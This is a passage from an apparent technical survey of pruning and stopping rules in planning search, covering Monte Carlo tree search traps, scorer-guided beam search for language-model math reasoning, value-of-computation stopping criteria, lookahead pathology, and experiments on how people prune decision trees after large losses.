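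Such traps are common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. The researchers checked positions from 200 of these games for traps up to level 5. Of the positions reached after 47 single moves, about 12 percent contained one. Such traps are unlikely in Go, where a player wins by controlling territory across the whole board and a game rarely ends suddenly.

They then gave UCT as many positions to examine as an exhaustive search would need to find the trap. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, the move into the trap should score −1. The table shows UCT's estimates for one position at each level:

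| Trap level | UCT's preferred move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT rated a losing move almost as highly as the move it ranked best. It may have sampled the losing move too rarely, so the researchers started the search inside the trap. In the level-3 trap, UCT then found the win and its estimate dropped to −1. In the level-5 trap, the estimate stayed above −0.15 even with ten times the effort of the exhaustive search. In the level-7 trap, UCT succeeded in only some runs.

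In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70 percent of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, and in the level-7 trap nearly 95 percent. It searched promising lines far ahead and neglected the few replies that decided the game. Averaging makes this worse, because one winning reply hardly changes the average when most of the sampled replies are harmless.

These experiments used UCT without a learned evaluation of positions, and the detailed estimates come from a few boards. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* found that UCT improved significantly when the researchers added an evaluation function. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, guided a Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network trained through self-play, and it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Monte Carlo tree search can therefore work in chess despite the traps,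 but a planner that relies on random simulations is poorly suited to finding them.

### Learned scorers in language-model search

Language models can also search a tree when they solve a mathematical problem. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) models this as an MDP in which an action is the next step of written reasoning and a state is the partial solution. Each action has only one possible outcome, because it just adds a step to the text. A partial solution has a value of 1 if some continuation leads to a correct solution, and 0 otherwise. The planner can't compute this value during the search, so a second model, the scorer, estimates it.

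Beam search is a common pruning method. At each step, the language model writes K candidate partial solutions. The planner keeps the b candidates with the highest scores, permanently discards the rest, and has the model extend each remaining candidate in K/b ways. As with the softmax threshold, a candidate with a low early score is discarded even if it could have led to a good solution.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often pruning discards viable partial solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, a scorer trained to predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, and beams that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They counted a candidate as viable if the model reached the correct answer from it at least once in 4 attempts for school-level problems or 16 for competition problems.

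Between 77 and 89 percent of the failed searches had produced at least one viable candidate and then discarded all of them. In the rest, the model failed to write a viable candidate at some step. These percentages cover only failed searches, so they don't give the chance that any one cut is wrong. The labels are also imperfect, because a few completions can miss a viable candidate and a completion can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. But the pattern held for both models and every set of problems, so the scorer was the main obstacle.

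Pruning did more harm in larger searches. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with sampling complete solutions, and counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct. On school-level problems, a beam search guided by a scorer of individual steps led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but trailed by about 5 when each produced 32. On competition problems, a beam search guided by a different kind of scorer fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32, even though it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept. If the scorer misjudges one stage, beam search can discard every path to a correct solution, whereas independent samples can still succeed in different ways.

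Good actions are sometimes discarded partly because scores are noisy. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show that picking the highest score favours candidates that the scorer has overrated by chance. Suppose a single viable candidate deserves a score 2 points higher than any other, and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The viable candidate comes first 92 percent of the time against one competitor, but only 38 percent of the time against 63, because random error will probably lift at least one of them above it. Keeping several candidates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the viable candidate is then discarded only if several others outscore it.

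The best beam width depends on the scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared a trained scorer of reasoning steps with perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a text. With the trained scorer, all three language models tested did best at the widest beam, four candidates. No beam improved on a single sample when perplexity was the scorer. On high-school biology questions, for example, one model scored 59.7 percent with a beam of four and 63.0 percent without search, which used a quarter of the computation.

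More computation won't always make up for a bad scorer. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs a problem in which the language model assigns higher likelihood to the beginnings of inferior solutions than to the beginning of the best one. A beam search that prunes by likelihood then has a fixed chance of losing the best solution, however many samples it draws, whereas UCT would eventually return to it.

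*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) reports that solutions with a low score after the first step rarely reached the acceptance threshold later, which suggests that early scores don't always mislead. But it compares early scores with final scores, not with correct answers, so a consistently wrong scorer could produce the same pattern.

A high survival rate for the best branch can be weak evidence of good pruning, because the branches may all be equally good. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a planner that prunes branches inside a language model's computation, before the model has written any text. On tasks that the scorer had not seen in training, the best branch survived 96 of 99 cuts. But in 35 of the 48 tasks overall, every branch earned the same reward, so any cut would have kept a best one.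 On 180 harder questions, the planner did better than 95 percent of random cuts, but by a small margin (0.456 against 0.439).

### Giving discarded branches another chance

Yu and colleagues tried sampling survivors from a softmax of the scores instead of always keeping the top eight, which gave low-scoring candidates some chance of surviving. This raised the share of selection steps that kept a viable candidate by about 2 percentage points on school-level problems, and by up to 12 points on competition problems of a difficulty missing from the training data. On the harder sets, the gains were generally larger when the softmax was flatter (lower precision). It makes sense to give scores less weight when the scorer is unreliable. The test covered only the selection steps, so it doesn't show how many more problems a complete search would solve.

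Joo and Klabjan keep a varied set of candidates that would still look good if the scores were somewhat wrong. Their method improved on ordinary scorer-guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average and beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings.

Another option is to keep discarded candidates in memory. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores every partial solution with its score, so the search can return to it later. If each round produces N candidates, the store holds at most N × t candidates after t rounds, far fewer than the full tree.

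Storing passed-over candidates isn't enough. If the planner always extends the highest-scoring candidates in the store, the ones it has just extended still outrank those it passed over, so it never returns to an older candidate. Tran and colleagues address this by having the planner draw a random subset of the store each round and extend the best candidates in it. Overrated candidates are sometimes left out of the subset, which lets the planner extend underrated ones. The planner draws a smaller subset when the average score is low, which it treats as a sign that the scorer has little confidence in any candidate. On mathematical problems, this method and a related one based on weighted sampling were more accurate than standard scorer-guided searches for the same amount of generated text.

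## Deciding when to stop searching

An agent also needs a rule for ending the whole search. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this problem. The agent may have a fixed amount of computation, it may have to judge whether further search is worth the computation it uses, or it may have to continue until it can prove that its choice is the best. The bounds used in exact pruning can provide this proof, but many planners run out of time before they reach it.

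### Running out of time

A deadline can fall in the middle of a search. Iterative deepening searches the whole tree to depth 1, then to depth 2, and so on, so when time runs out, the agent still has the choice from the last search it completed. With six branches per step, repeating the shallower searches adds only about 20 percent to the time the deepest one takes.

In Sengupta's *Depth or Description?* (2026), agents pay to ask questions before predicting a hidden label. One planner without this precaution looked three questions ahead under a cap on its work. If it hit the cap before fully evaluating any first question, it fell back on a search of one question ahead. With a cap of 4,096 search steps per decision, it did worse than a planner that looked only two questions ahead, by 38 percentage points on one benchmark. When Sengupta had it complete the two-question search first and keep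 that choice as the fallback, it never did worse than the two-question planner.

The order in which a deeper search evaluates actions also matters, because an interrupted search can only switch to an action it has finished evaluating. In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, an agent that chose Safe at depth 1 will take Safe if time runs out at depth 2 before it has evaluated Inspect. Sengupta found a similar difficulty with questions that are useful only for showing which other questions to ask. A shallow search assigns them little value, so a planner that orders questions by shallow value evaluates them last. Ordering questions by how much they reveal about the hidden cause halved the work needed to match a full three-question search.

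### Stopping when one action looks clearly best

With only a time budget, an agent spends as long on easy decisions as on hard ones. Some planners therefore also stop when one action at the root looks clearly better than the rest. pymdp, for example, ends the search if the entropy of the root action probabilities, −Σ p ln p, drops below 0.5. Three equally likely actions have an entropy of about 1.10.

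In the running example, Inspect scores 2 less than Safe after one step. At the default precision of 1, Safe gets a probability of 0.88, Inspect 0.12, and Risky almost 0. The entropy is about 0.37, so the search ends and the agent takes Safe, worth 1, instead of Inspect, worth 8.55. Adding Inspect's information gain of 0.20 to its score raises the entropy only to 0.41, so the search still ends.

At this precision, the pruning threshold of 1/16 would have kept Inspect for the next step, but the stopping rule ends the search first. When only two actions are serious candidates, the entropy falls below 0.5 and the search stops once the leader is about 1.4 ahead. The pruning threshold removes the weaker action only at a lead of 2.7. Both leads shrink in the same proportion as precision rises, so with two serious candidates the stopping rule always applies before the pruning threshold.

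The rule fails because entropy measures how far apart the current estimates are, not how wrong they may be. Safe's estimate is exact, since Safe ends the episode. Inspect's estimate leaves out everything the agent could do with the result, which could be worth as much as 10. That possible error is much larger than a lead of 2. The rule can also waste effort. If two actions are equally good and better than the rest, the entropy never falls below 0.69, so the search continues to its horizon even though the choice between them doesn't matter.

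pymdp's T-maze tutorial sets the entropy threshold to zero, which switches the rule off because entropy is never negative. The default would have allowed the search to continue there too, but only just, since the entropy after one step is 0.52. pymdp's *Sophisticated inference on a Generalized T-Maze* also sets the threshold to zero. In that maze only one of the cues leads to a reward, and a one-step search finds both cues equally attractive. A third tutorial, pymdp's *Sophisticated inference on Graph Worlds*, keeps the default.

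A better test would take account of how much evidence lies behind each estimate. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, developed one for planners that average the results of random simulations, with each result between 0 and 1. For an action that trails the leader by a gap g after n simulations, the value of one more simulation is at most

(1 − the leader's average) ÷ n × 2 exp(−1.37 × g² × n)

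The exponential bounds the probability that more simulations would put this action ahead, and the first factor bounds how much the agent could gain. A similar formula covers the chance that the leader falls behind. The agent stops when the bound from every such formula is below the utility lost by running one more simulation. If that loss is one millionth, an agent choosing between actions that average 0.6 and 0.4 stops after 156 simulations of each. If the averages are 0.51 and 0.49, it needs about 8,600 of each.

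Hay and colleagues added this test to a program that plays Go on a 9×9 board, and let it save unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against the ordinary UCT version. They also changed how the program distributed simulations among its first moves, so stopping early accounts for only part of the gain.

The test accounts only for random error. If poor play biases the simulations' results in a consistent direction, as random play does after Inspect, running more simulations makes the agent more confident in a wrong value.

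### The value of computation

The Go test applies an older idea. In 1968, Matheson and Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much each was expected to improve the final decision, and Russell and Wefald developed the approach starting in the late 1980s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the improvement in the decision that the agent expects from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computation involved. The agent should keep computing until no computation has a positive value, then act.

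If the agent is going to act straight after the computation, its value is

(expected value of the best-looking action afterwards) − (value of the best-looking action now) − cost

The expected benefit of searching further, ignoring the time and computation it takes, is never negative, because the agent can ignore the result. It is zero if no possible result would change the agent's choice.

A computation's information gain can differ from its value. Tuisov proves that the two are equal when the agent's task is to report probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. In other tasks they can differ by any factor. For example, one computation might reveal the result of a coin toss that hardly matters, while another reveals whether a disaster with a probability of 5 percent will happen. The first yields 1 bit of information and the second only 0.29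 bits, but the second can be worth far more.

Tuisov also proves that I nats of information are worth at most the largest possible loss multiplied by √(I/2). In the running example, the worst mistake is taking Risky when it yields −1000, which loses 1001 compared with Safe. The 0.20 nats from inspecting could be worth up to about 315. They are actually worth 8.55 before subtracting the cost of inspecting, but they added only 0.20 to Inspect's score.

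An agent that follows the value of computation has no fixed limit on how long it thinks. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action succeeds with probability 1/2, and another has a success probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely. The agent can simulate the second action at a small cost. Whenever it has seen equally many successes and failures, its belief is the same as at the start, so another simulation is worth as much as the first, however many the agent has already run. Long runs are rare. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information is worth 1/12 in this example, so at a cost of 0.001 per simulation, the agent runs at most about 83 simulations on average.

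### Looking only one computation ahead

Calculating the exact value of a computation is generally as hard as the original search, because that value depends on every later computation. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will perform one more computation and then act. Hay and colleagues prove that this rule continues the search only when continuing is optimal, though it may stop too soon.

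Suppose Safe is worth 1, and another action costs 1 and has two equally likely outcomes. The agent's leaf value for the situation after each outcome is 0, but the true value is equally likely to be 3 or −3, independently for the two. One expansion reveals one of these values. Even if it turns out to be 3, the action is worth only −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the agent would still take Safe. The short-sighted rule therefore values either expansion at nothing and stops. But if both values are 3, the action is worth 2. The agent should expand one outcome, and expand the other only if the first result is good. With a cost of c per expansion, this plan is worth

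−c + 0.5 × (0.5 − c) = 0.25 − 1.5c

The agent should therefore keep searching if an expansion costs less than 1/6.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the correct test for an agent that chooses how many rounds of internal computation to run. The agent should compare stopping now with the best result it could reach by stopping at any later round, after subtracting a penalty for the extra computation. The gain from the next round alone isn't enough to decide.

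The same problem arises when an agent gathers information from the world. In one of Sengupta's examples, the label is determined by whether three random bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only one or two of the bits reveals nothing about the label, so a search that looks only one or two questions ahead finds no benefit in asking any. If a correct prediction scores 1 and each question subtracts 0.03, a search that looks three questions ahead finds that asking for all three bits scores 0.91.

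Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further computations but assumes they all concern the same action. This policy would find the two-expansion plan above, but it would miss cases where the agent must examine two actions together. In tests with 25 actions, it did much better than the short-sighted rule, which soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

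When there are only a few pieces of information to gather, a program can evaluate every combination in advance. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for a flu-monitoring system that can acquire up to four more sources of data. The method works backwards through all 16 combinations for each past record, then trains a controller to make similar decisions from the data acquired so far.

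### Searching until habits are good enough

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, apply the value of computation to a model of how animals and people plan. Their planner searches part of the tree and uses habits as leaf values. A habit here is a stored average of the rewards that followed an action in the past, along with a measure of how uncertain that average is. The planner repeats three steps:

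1. For each path from the root to an unexpanded leaf, it adds up the predicted rewards and the discounted habit value. This gives an estimate with standard deviation σ.
2. It calculates how much one more expansion along each path should improve its choice, which Sezener and colleagues call the value of uncertainty resolution.
3. It expands the path with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of an expansion. Otherwise it acts.

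The cost is the time an expansion takes multiplied by the average reward the agent earns per unit of time, since thinking delays earning.

Each expansion pushes the habit value one step further into the future, so discounting reduces the standard deviation from σ to γσ. Before expanding, the planner doesn't know what the new estimate will be. It expects the estimate to stay the same on average and to vary with standard deviation s = σ√(1 − γ²). Let g be the gap between the path's estimate and the best one (or between the best and the second best, if the path is itself the best). The value of expanding the path is then

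s × [φ(g/s) − (g/s) × Φ(−g/s)]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−g/s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −g/s.

If a path trails by 2, as Inspect trails Safe, and γ = 0.95, expanding it is worth about 1.6 when σ is 20 but about 0.0001 when σ is 2. The entropy at the root would be the same in both cases.

In the first simulation, the planner started at the centre of a 7×7 grid, with a penalty of 1 for each move and a goal in the bottom right corner. Without any experience, it searched almost evenly in all directions. After ten random practice runs from every square, it searched mainly towards the goal. In the second simulation, some paths began with a large loss. The larger the loss, the less often the planner searched beyond it, because a path with a much lower total than the best one is unlikely to catch up. The planner searched these paths more often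 when it could make more expansions.

The simulations tested where the planner searches more than they tested when it stops. Sezener and colleagues gave the planner a random number of expansions in the grid task, and in the second task they deliberately left out the rule that stops the search when the value is too low. The theory does predict that the planner will search less deeply as its habits become more accurate or as it has less time.

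The formula assumes that habit values are equally uncertain everywhere, so an expansion reduces uncertainty only through discounting. With γ = 1, s is zero and no expansion has any value. In the undiscounted running example, the method would stop after one step and take Safe, although one more step would remove all doubt about Inspect. Sezener and colleagues point out that estimates often improve for other reasons, such as when a chess game nears its end, but their formula leaves these out. The formula also requires the result of every action to be certain, and it assumes that the agent acts after one more expansion, so it can stop too soon, like other short-sighted rules.

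### When deeper search makes the choice worse

Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions even when computing time is unlimited, an effect called lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trace this finding to the early 1980s, when Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial board games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves.

A small calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each player has two moves, and a won position has exactly one winning move. The program evaluates positions at its depth limit and has a 10 percent chance of misjudging each one, independently of the others. One level up, a lost position looks won if the program misjudges either of the two positions that follow it, which happens 19 percent of the time. Two levels above the depth limit,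 the program misjudges about 17 percent of won and lost positions alike, and four levels above it about 27 percent. With 20 moves instead of two, the 19 percent rises to 88 percent, because one overrated move is enough to make a lost position look won.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bound on leaf errors. That bound shrinks with depth only because of discounting, and a game that ends in a win or a loss has no discounting.

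Yet chess programs generally play better when they search deeper. Nau and colleagues reviewed the competing explanations in 2010 and concluded that pathology is strongest when players have many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function gives only a few distinct scores. In most real games, a good position tends to lead to other good positions, but Nau and colleagues found pathology in some parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah.

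Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested another explanation, that the artificial games could be won only at the very bottom of the tree. Minimax was pathological when the program detected wins only there, but not when it could also detect wins higher up, which gave it some leaf values that were certain to be right.

*Learning to Play* describes search pathology as infrequent in practice, but Nguyen and Ramanujan found that it can also occur in UCT. They built artificial games in which one move from a won position was guaranteed to keep the win, and they could set the probability that any other move would lose it. They called this probability the critical rate. They ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 simulations per decision. At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's choices worse in every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly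 when there were many moves and UCT explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. The pathology also occurred in minimax, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that UCT can be pathological at a critical rate of 1 even if it evaluates every position perfectly. UCT averages the results below each move, and deep in these games the share of won positions is almost the same after a good move as after a bad one. The proof requires an extreme exploration constant, with c at about 8,500 for 1,000 simulations, but the experiments often showed pathology at much lower values of c.

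The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the sampled chess positions, but that alone evidently isn't enough to make deeper search harmful in chess. One possible reason is that the artificial games draw each position's evaluation at random, whereas a chess program is likely to misjudge similar positions in similar ways.

Backgammon, where dice rolls add chance outcomes to the tree, shows no sign of the problem at shallow depths. *PureTD* (2026) reports that a backgammon program's error rate, as scored by a stronger analysis program, fell from 0.80 without search to 0.40 with one ply of lookahead and 0.29 with two. Averaging over dice rolls may help by letting some errors cancel.

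Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions even when there is no opponent and the model is accurate. Sengupta constructs a problem in which an agent asks four of five free yes/no questions and then predicts a label, replanning after every answer. The agent is always right when it looks two questions ahead, but only 28 times in 29 when it looks three ahead, even though the three-question plan looks better at the start. Each search treats the prediction after its last question as final, so the three-question search picks the best questions for an agent that can ask only three, when this agent can ask four. Iterative deepening can't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the search's own estimates don't get worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend measuring how performance changes with search effort in the intended domain before using a planner like UCT widely.

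## How people prune their plans

People can't search large planning trees exhaustively either, and active inference researchers cite human behaviour to support pruning rules such as the Occam window. The best-known evidence that people stop searching after a large loss comes from *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), in which 46 healthy volunteers played a planning game.

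### A game with six states

Each volunteer saw six boxes on a screen, representing six states, and moved between them by pressing one of two keys. Each key always led from a given box to the same next box. Every move gained 140 or 20 pence, lost 20 pence, or lost a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the volunteer's group. Plus and minus signs under each box showed roughly how much the moves from it would gain or lose, but the volunteers had to remember where each key led.

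The volunteers first practised until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. They then played 48 rounds, the first 24 of which counted as practice. Each round started from a random box and allowed two to eight moves. The aim was to earn as much money as possible over the whole round. In half of the rounds, the volunteers had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing the results in between, so they had to plan ahead.

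An eight-move round has 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. Ignoring everything after a large loss makes the tree much smaller, but the gain of 140 sometimes lay just behind such a loss. From one of the boxes, with three moves left, the choice was between losing the large amount, then losing 20 and gaining 140, or taking a path of small gains and losses that came to −20:

| Large loss | Total through the loss | Best total avoiding it | Cost of avoiding it |
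|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | 50 | −20 | 70 |

When the large loss was 140, people could always avoid it by taking an equally good path, so pruning cost them nothing. In the other two groups, pruning could cost them money.

### The pruning model

Huys and colleagues compared several models of how the volunteers valued their moves. The simplest searches every sequence to the end. A second model stops with the same probability at each step and values everything beyond that point at zero. The pruning model has two stopping rates, one for large losses and one for all other moves:

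Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − q) × max Q(s′, a′)

This is Bellman's equation for moves whose results are certain, except that 1 − q replaces the discount factor, because the formula averages over all the places where the search might stop. The stopping rate q has one value if the action brings the large loss and another if it doesn't. A higher rate after large losses gives less weight to whatever follows them, but the losses themselves still count in full.

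To see what the two rates do, take a stopping rate of 0.45 after a large loss and 0.20 otherwise. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, estimated these values in a pilot of a similar game and describe them as comparable to those of Huys and colleagues. In the three-move example with a large loss of 70, the two paths are worth

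through the loss = −70 + 0.55 × (−20 + 0.80 × 140) = −19.4

avoiding it = −20 + 0.80 × (20 + 0.80 × (−20)) = −16.8

The path that avoids the loss looks slightly better, although its actual total is 70 lower. If the stopping rate were 0.20 everywhere, the path through the loss would be worth 3.6 and would look much better.

The full search predicted 77 percent of the volunteers' choices. Adding a single stopping rate improved the fit, and a separate rate for large losses improved it again, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The best model, which also included a pull towards boxes that had usually led to good results, predicted 91 percent of choices. For example, one box gave access to the gain of 140. With only one move left, volunteers could no longer collect that gain, but about 40 percent of the time they still moved to the box and lost 20, when the other key would have gained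 them 20.

Of the 46 volunteers, 40 had a higher stopping rate after large losses than after other moves.

### Pruning or loss aversion

Loss aversion, people's frequent tendency to dislike losing an amount more than they like gaining it, could produce the same choices as pruning. For example, a sequence might pay −20, −100 and then 140, for a total of 20. Someone who stops thinking at the large loss values the sequence at −120, and so does someone who considers all of it but feels the loss of 100 as if it were 240.

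Choices over many sequences can distinguish loss aversion from pruning, because a loss-averse person still responds to the outcomes that follow a large loss, while a person who prunes responds to them less. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models in which each of the four payoffs could have any subjective value. The volunteers appeared to weigh large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains. But a separate stopping rate for large losses still improved the fit, and letting the payoff values vary did not usefully improve the best model.

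### Pruning when it costs money

The stopping rate after large losses did not differ detectably between the groups, although pruning did not reduce income in one group and reduced it substantially in the others. The group whose large loss was smallest therefore gave up the most income by avoiding it. Huys and colleagues conclude that this pruning is Pavlovian, a reflex that persists whether or not it helps. They compare it to the behavior of pigeons that keep pecking a light that predicts food, even when each peck cancels the food.

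Volunteers did not always show this reflex. When the large loss was 70, they usually accepted it in the three-move example, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, and so missed the gain that followed. This could mean that people prune more when the tree is larger, but Huys and colleagues show that two fixed stopping rates can also produce this kind of pattern, because they combine differently depending on where the loss falls in the sequence.

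With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in stopping rates. Each group also saw only one size of large loss, so people may have been reacting to the worst available payoff rather than to a particular amount.

### Later experiments

Several studies have since found the same pattern. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) reports that people also break a long plan into shorter pieces and reuse pieces that have worked before. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) discusses an example from that study. The best five-move path from one box included two gains of 140 and three losses of 70, for a total of 70. People most often chose the second-best path, which was worth 60.

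Pruning would explain this choice, since the best path starts with a large loss, but so would planning in pieces. If people plan only as far as the first gain of 140, the path they chose looks better up to that point. A single choice isn't enough to tell which habit was responsible, and the chosen path earned only 10 points less than the best one.

A brain-imaging study by Lally and colleagues used the same kind of game. Roiser, who worked on the original experiment, reports in a talk abstract that every participant planned worse when the best sequence meant accepting a large loss.

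Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, tested 49 healthy people and 40 people with the disorder, using a large loss of 70. The pruning model again fitted best. People with the disorder pruned more than healthy people, and across both groups, people who pruned more won fewer points. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the healthy group's pruning, because those given a memory test afterwards recalled 96 percent of the moves and payoffs.

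Brinkmann and colleagues removed the need for memory by showing participants the whole network with every payoff. They also used hundreds of different networks, so the pattern doesn't depend on the layout of the original six boxes. In their main experiment, each of 177 participants watched the previous player's solution before entering their own. In some chains, the second player was an algorithm with the opposite bias, which rarely stopped at large losses and often stopped elsewhere. On networks where pruning hurts, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people at the same position in all-human chains. The advantage was smaller and uncertain for the next person and then disappeared. Participants often didn't adopt a better path they had seen, and they copied fewer moves from solutions that contained more large losses, even after the researchers controlled for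 the total score.

### Pruning and depression

In the 2012 experiment, volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, all of them mild, tended to prune more after large losses. An earlier theory by Dayan and Huys linked pruning to serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and predicted that people would prune less during a depressive episode. Someone who can't stop following unpleasant lines of thought might come to see the world as worse than it is.

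*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people. Both groups clearly pruned after large losses, and their stopping rates did not differ. The data were about 3.7 times as likely if the groups pruned equally as if they did not. Severity of depression did not predict pruning either.

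The experiment used only the large loss of 140, so it doesn't show whether depressed people prune differently when pruning costs money. The patients had only mild to moderate depression. The healthy participants' stopping rate after large losses was about 0.6, close to the figure from Lally and colleagues.

Faulkner and colleagues' estimates of loss aversion differed greatly from the original ones. Their participants weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss. In this game, an appetite for risk and a tendency to prune can partly offset each other, so either one is hard to measure exactly. The replications support any particular stopping rate less strongly than they support the general claim that people search less beyond large losses.

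### How far ahead people plan

Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, measured planning depth in a game where players steer a spaceship between planets to collect fuel, with three moves per round. The 57 adults aged 18 to 35 planned an average of about 2.2 steps ahead, and the 50 adults aged 65 to 75 planned about 1.5. These averages are estimates from the model that best fitted the players' choices.

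Both groups took about eight seconds to choose their first move, so rushing does not explain why the older players planned less far ahead. Across players, planning depth correlated with thinking time (0.45) and more strongly with score (0.76). The first correlation fits the idea that deeper planning takes time, but it doesn't show how far the same person would plan under a deadline. When the results of moves were less predictable, both groups thought for less time and planned very slightly less far ahead. Sass and colleagues suggest that players save effort when they expect they will have to replan anyway.

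Some evidence suggests that practice helps. Lavalley and colleagues had everyone play twice, and the healthy group's stopping rate on moves without large losses fell in the second session, meaning they searched further on ordinary branches. However, one extra session does not make people experts, and the group with methamphetamine use disorder showed no such change.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

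The spaceship game also provides the closest human evidence for a probability threshold. On each move, players could go to the neighbouring planet with certainty or jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target with probability 0.9 and otherwise landed on one of the two planets next to the target, with probability 0.05 each. In the less predictable rounds, these probabilities were 0.5 and 0.25.

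Sass and colleagues compared models that included every outcome with models that treated each jump as certain to reach its target. The second kind fitted better for both age groups and at both levels of predictability. Ignoring misses reduces the tree from 4³ = 64 branches to 2³ = 8. In simulations, an agent that ignored misses scored as well as a full search in the predictable rounds and reached 89 percent of its performance in the less predictable ones.

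These results don't support a threshold of 1/16. Players apparently ignored outcomes with a probability of 1/4, which that threshold would keep, and in the less predictable rounds they ignored outcomes that made up half of the total probability. They may have planned only for the most likely result. The researchers also didn't test models with thresholds in between, so the data don't show where a cutoff would be.

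Ignoring unlikely outcomes also led to only small losses in this game, and Sass and colleagues leave open whether people would continue if the losses were larger. In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, an agent that ignored the less likely result would value Risky at 10. The players also marked down the value of jumps for their uncertainty, but at the average rates for the two age groups, Risky would still be worth 8.7 or 5.4, compared with 1 for Safe. People who knew about the possible loss of 1000 seem unlikely to take this gamble. Many people insure their homes against fire, even though the chance of one in any given year is far below 1 in 16.

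### From large losses to probability thresholds

The experiments on large losses don't show when to ignore an outcome because it is unlikely. People pruned heavily in the game used by Huys and colleagues, but every move had a single, certain result, so an outcome threshold of 1/16 would never have removed anything from the tree.

The action threshold is a little closer, since a large loss makes an action look bad and so lowers its softmax probability. But the two rules would often prune in different places. In Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot, the precision of people's choices was 0.012 per point. With two actions, the worse one would then fall below 1/16 only if it trailed by about 226 points. Payoffs ranged from −100 to 140, so based on immediate payoffs, the threshold would remove a move only when the worst possible payoff was paired with the best. People stopped far more readily. Volunteers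 in the 2012 experiment chose less randomly, which would reduce the gap needed for removal, but the threshold still wouldn't respond to losses as such, because it also removes an action that gains 20 points if the alternative is good enough.

The Occam window is the best match, because it abandons a plan whose running total has fallen far behind. But it predicts that people will prune more after a loss of 140 than after a loss of 70, since the larger loss puts a plan further behind. The account by Sezener and colleagues, in which larger losses make further search less worthwhile, predicts the same. Huys and colleagues found no such difference in their 2012 data. Across later studies, average pruning rates do rise with the size of the loss, from 0.36 in Lavalley and colleagues' healthy group (a loss of 70) to 0.45 in Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot (100) and about 0.6 in Faulkner and colleagues'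 healthy group (140). This is only a hint that size matters, because the studies also differed in their instructions, time limits and models.

People's pruning is also less final than either rule. A person with a stopping rate of 0.45 continues past a large loss more than half the time, whereas a threshold or window removes the same branch in every search. In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, the pruning formula with the rates above values Inspect at −1 + 0.80 × 9.55 = 6.64, so an agent using it would choose correctly. A person who stopped on one attempt in five would sometimes pick Safe, but on other attempts would find the value of inspecting. If inspecting brought a loss of 5 and this felt like a large loss, the formula would give −5 + 0.55 × 9.55 = 0.25. The agent would then take Safe, although Inspect is really worth 4.55.

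### Biological plausibility as an argument

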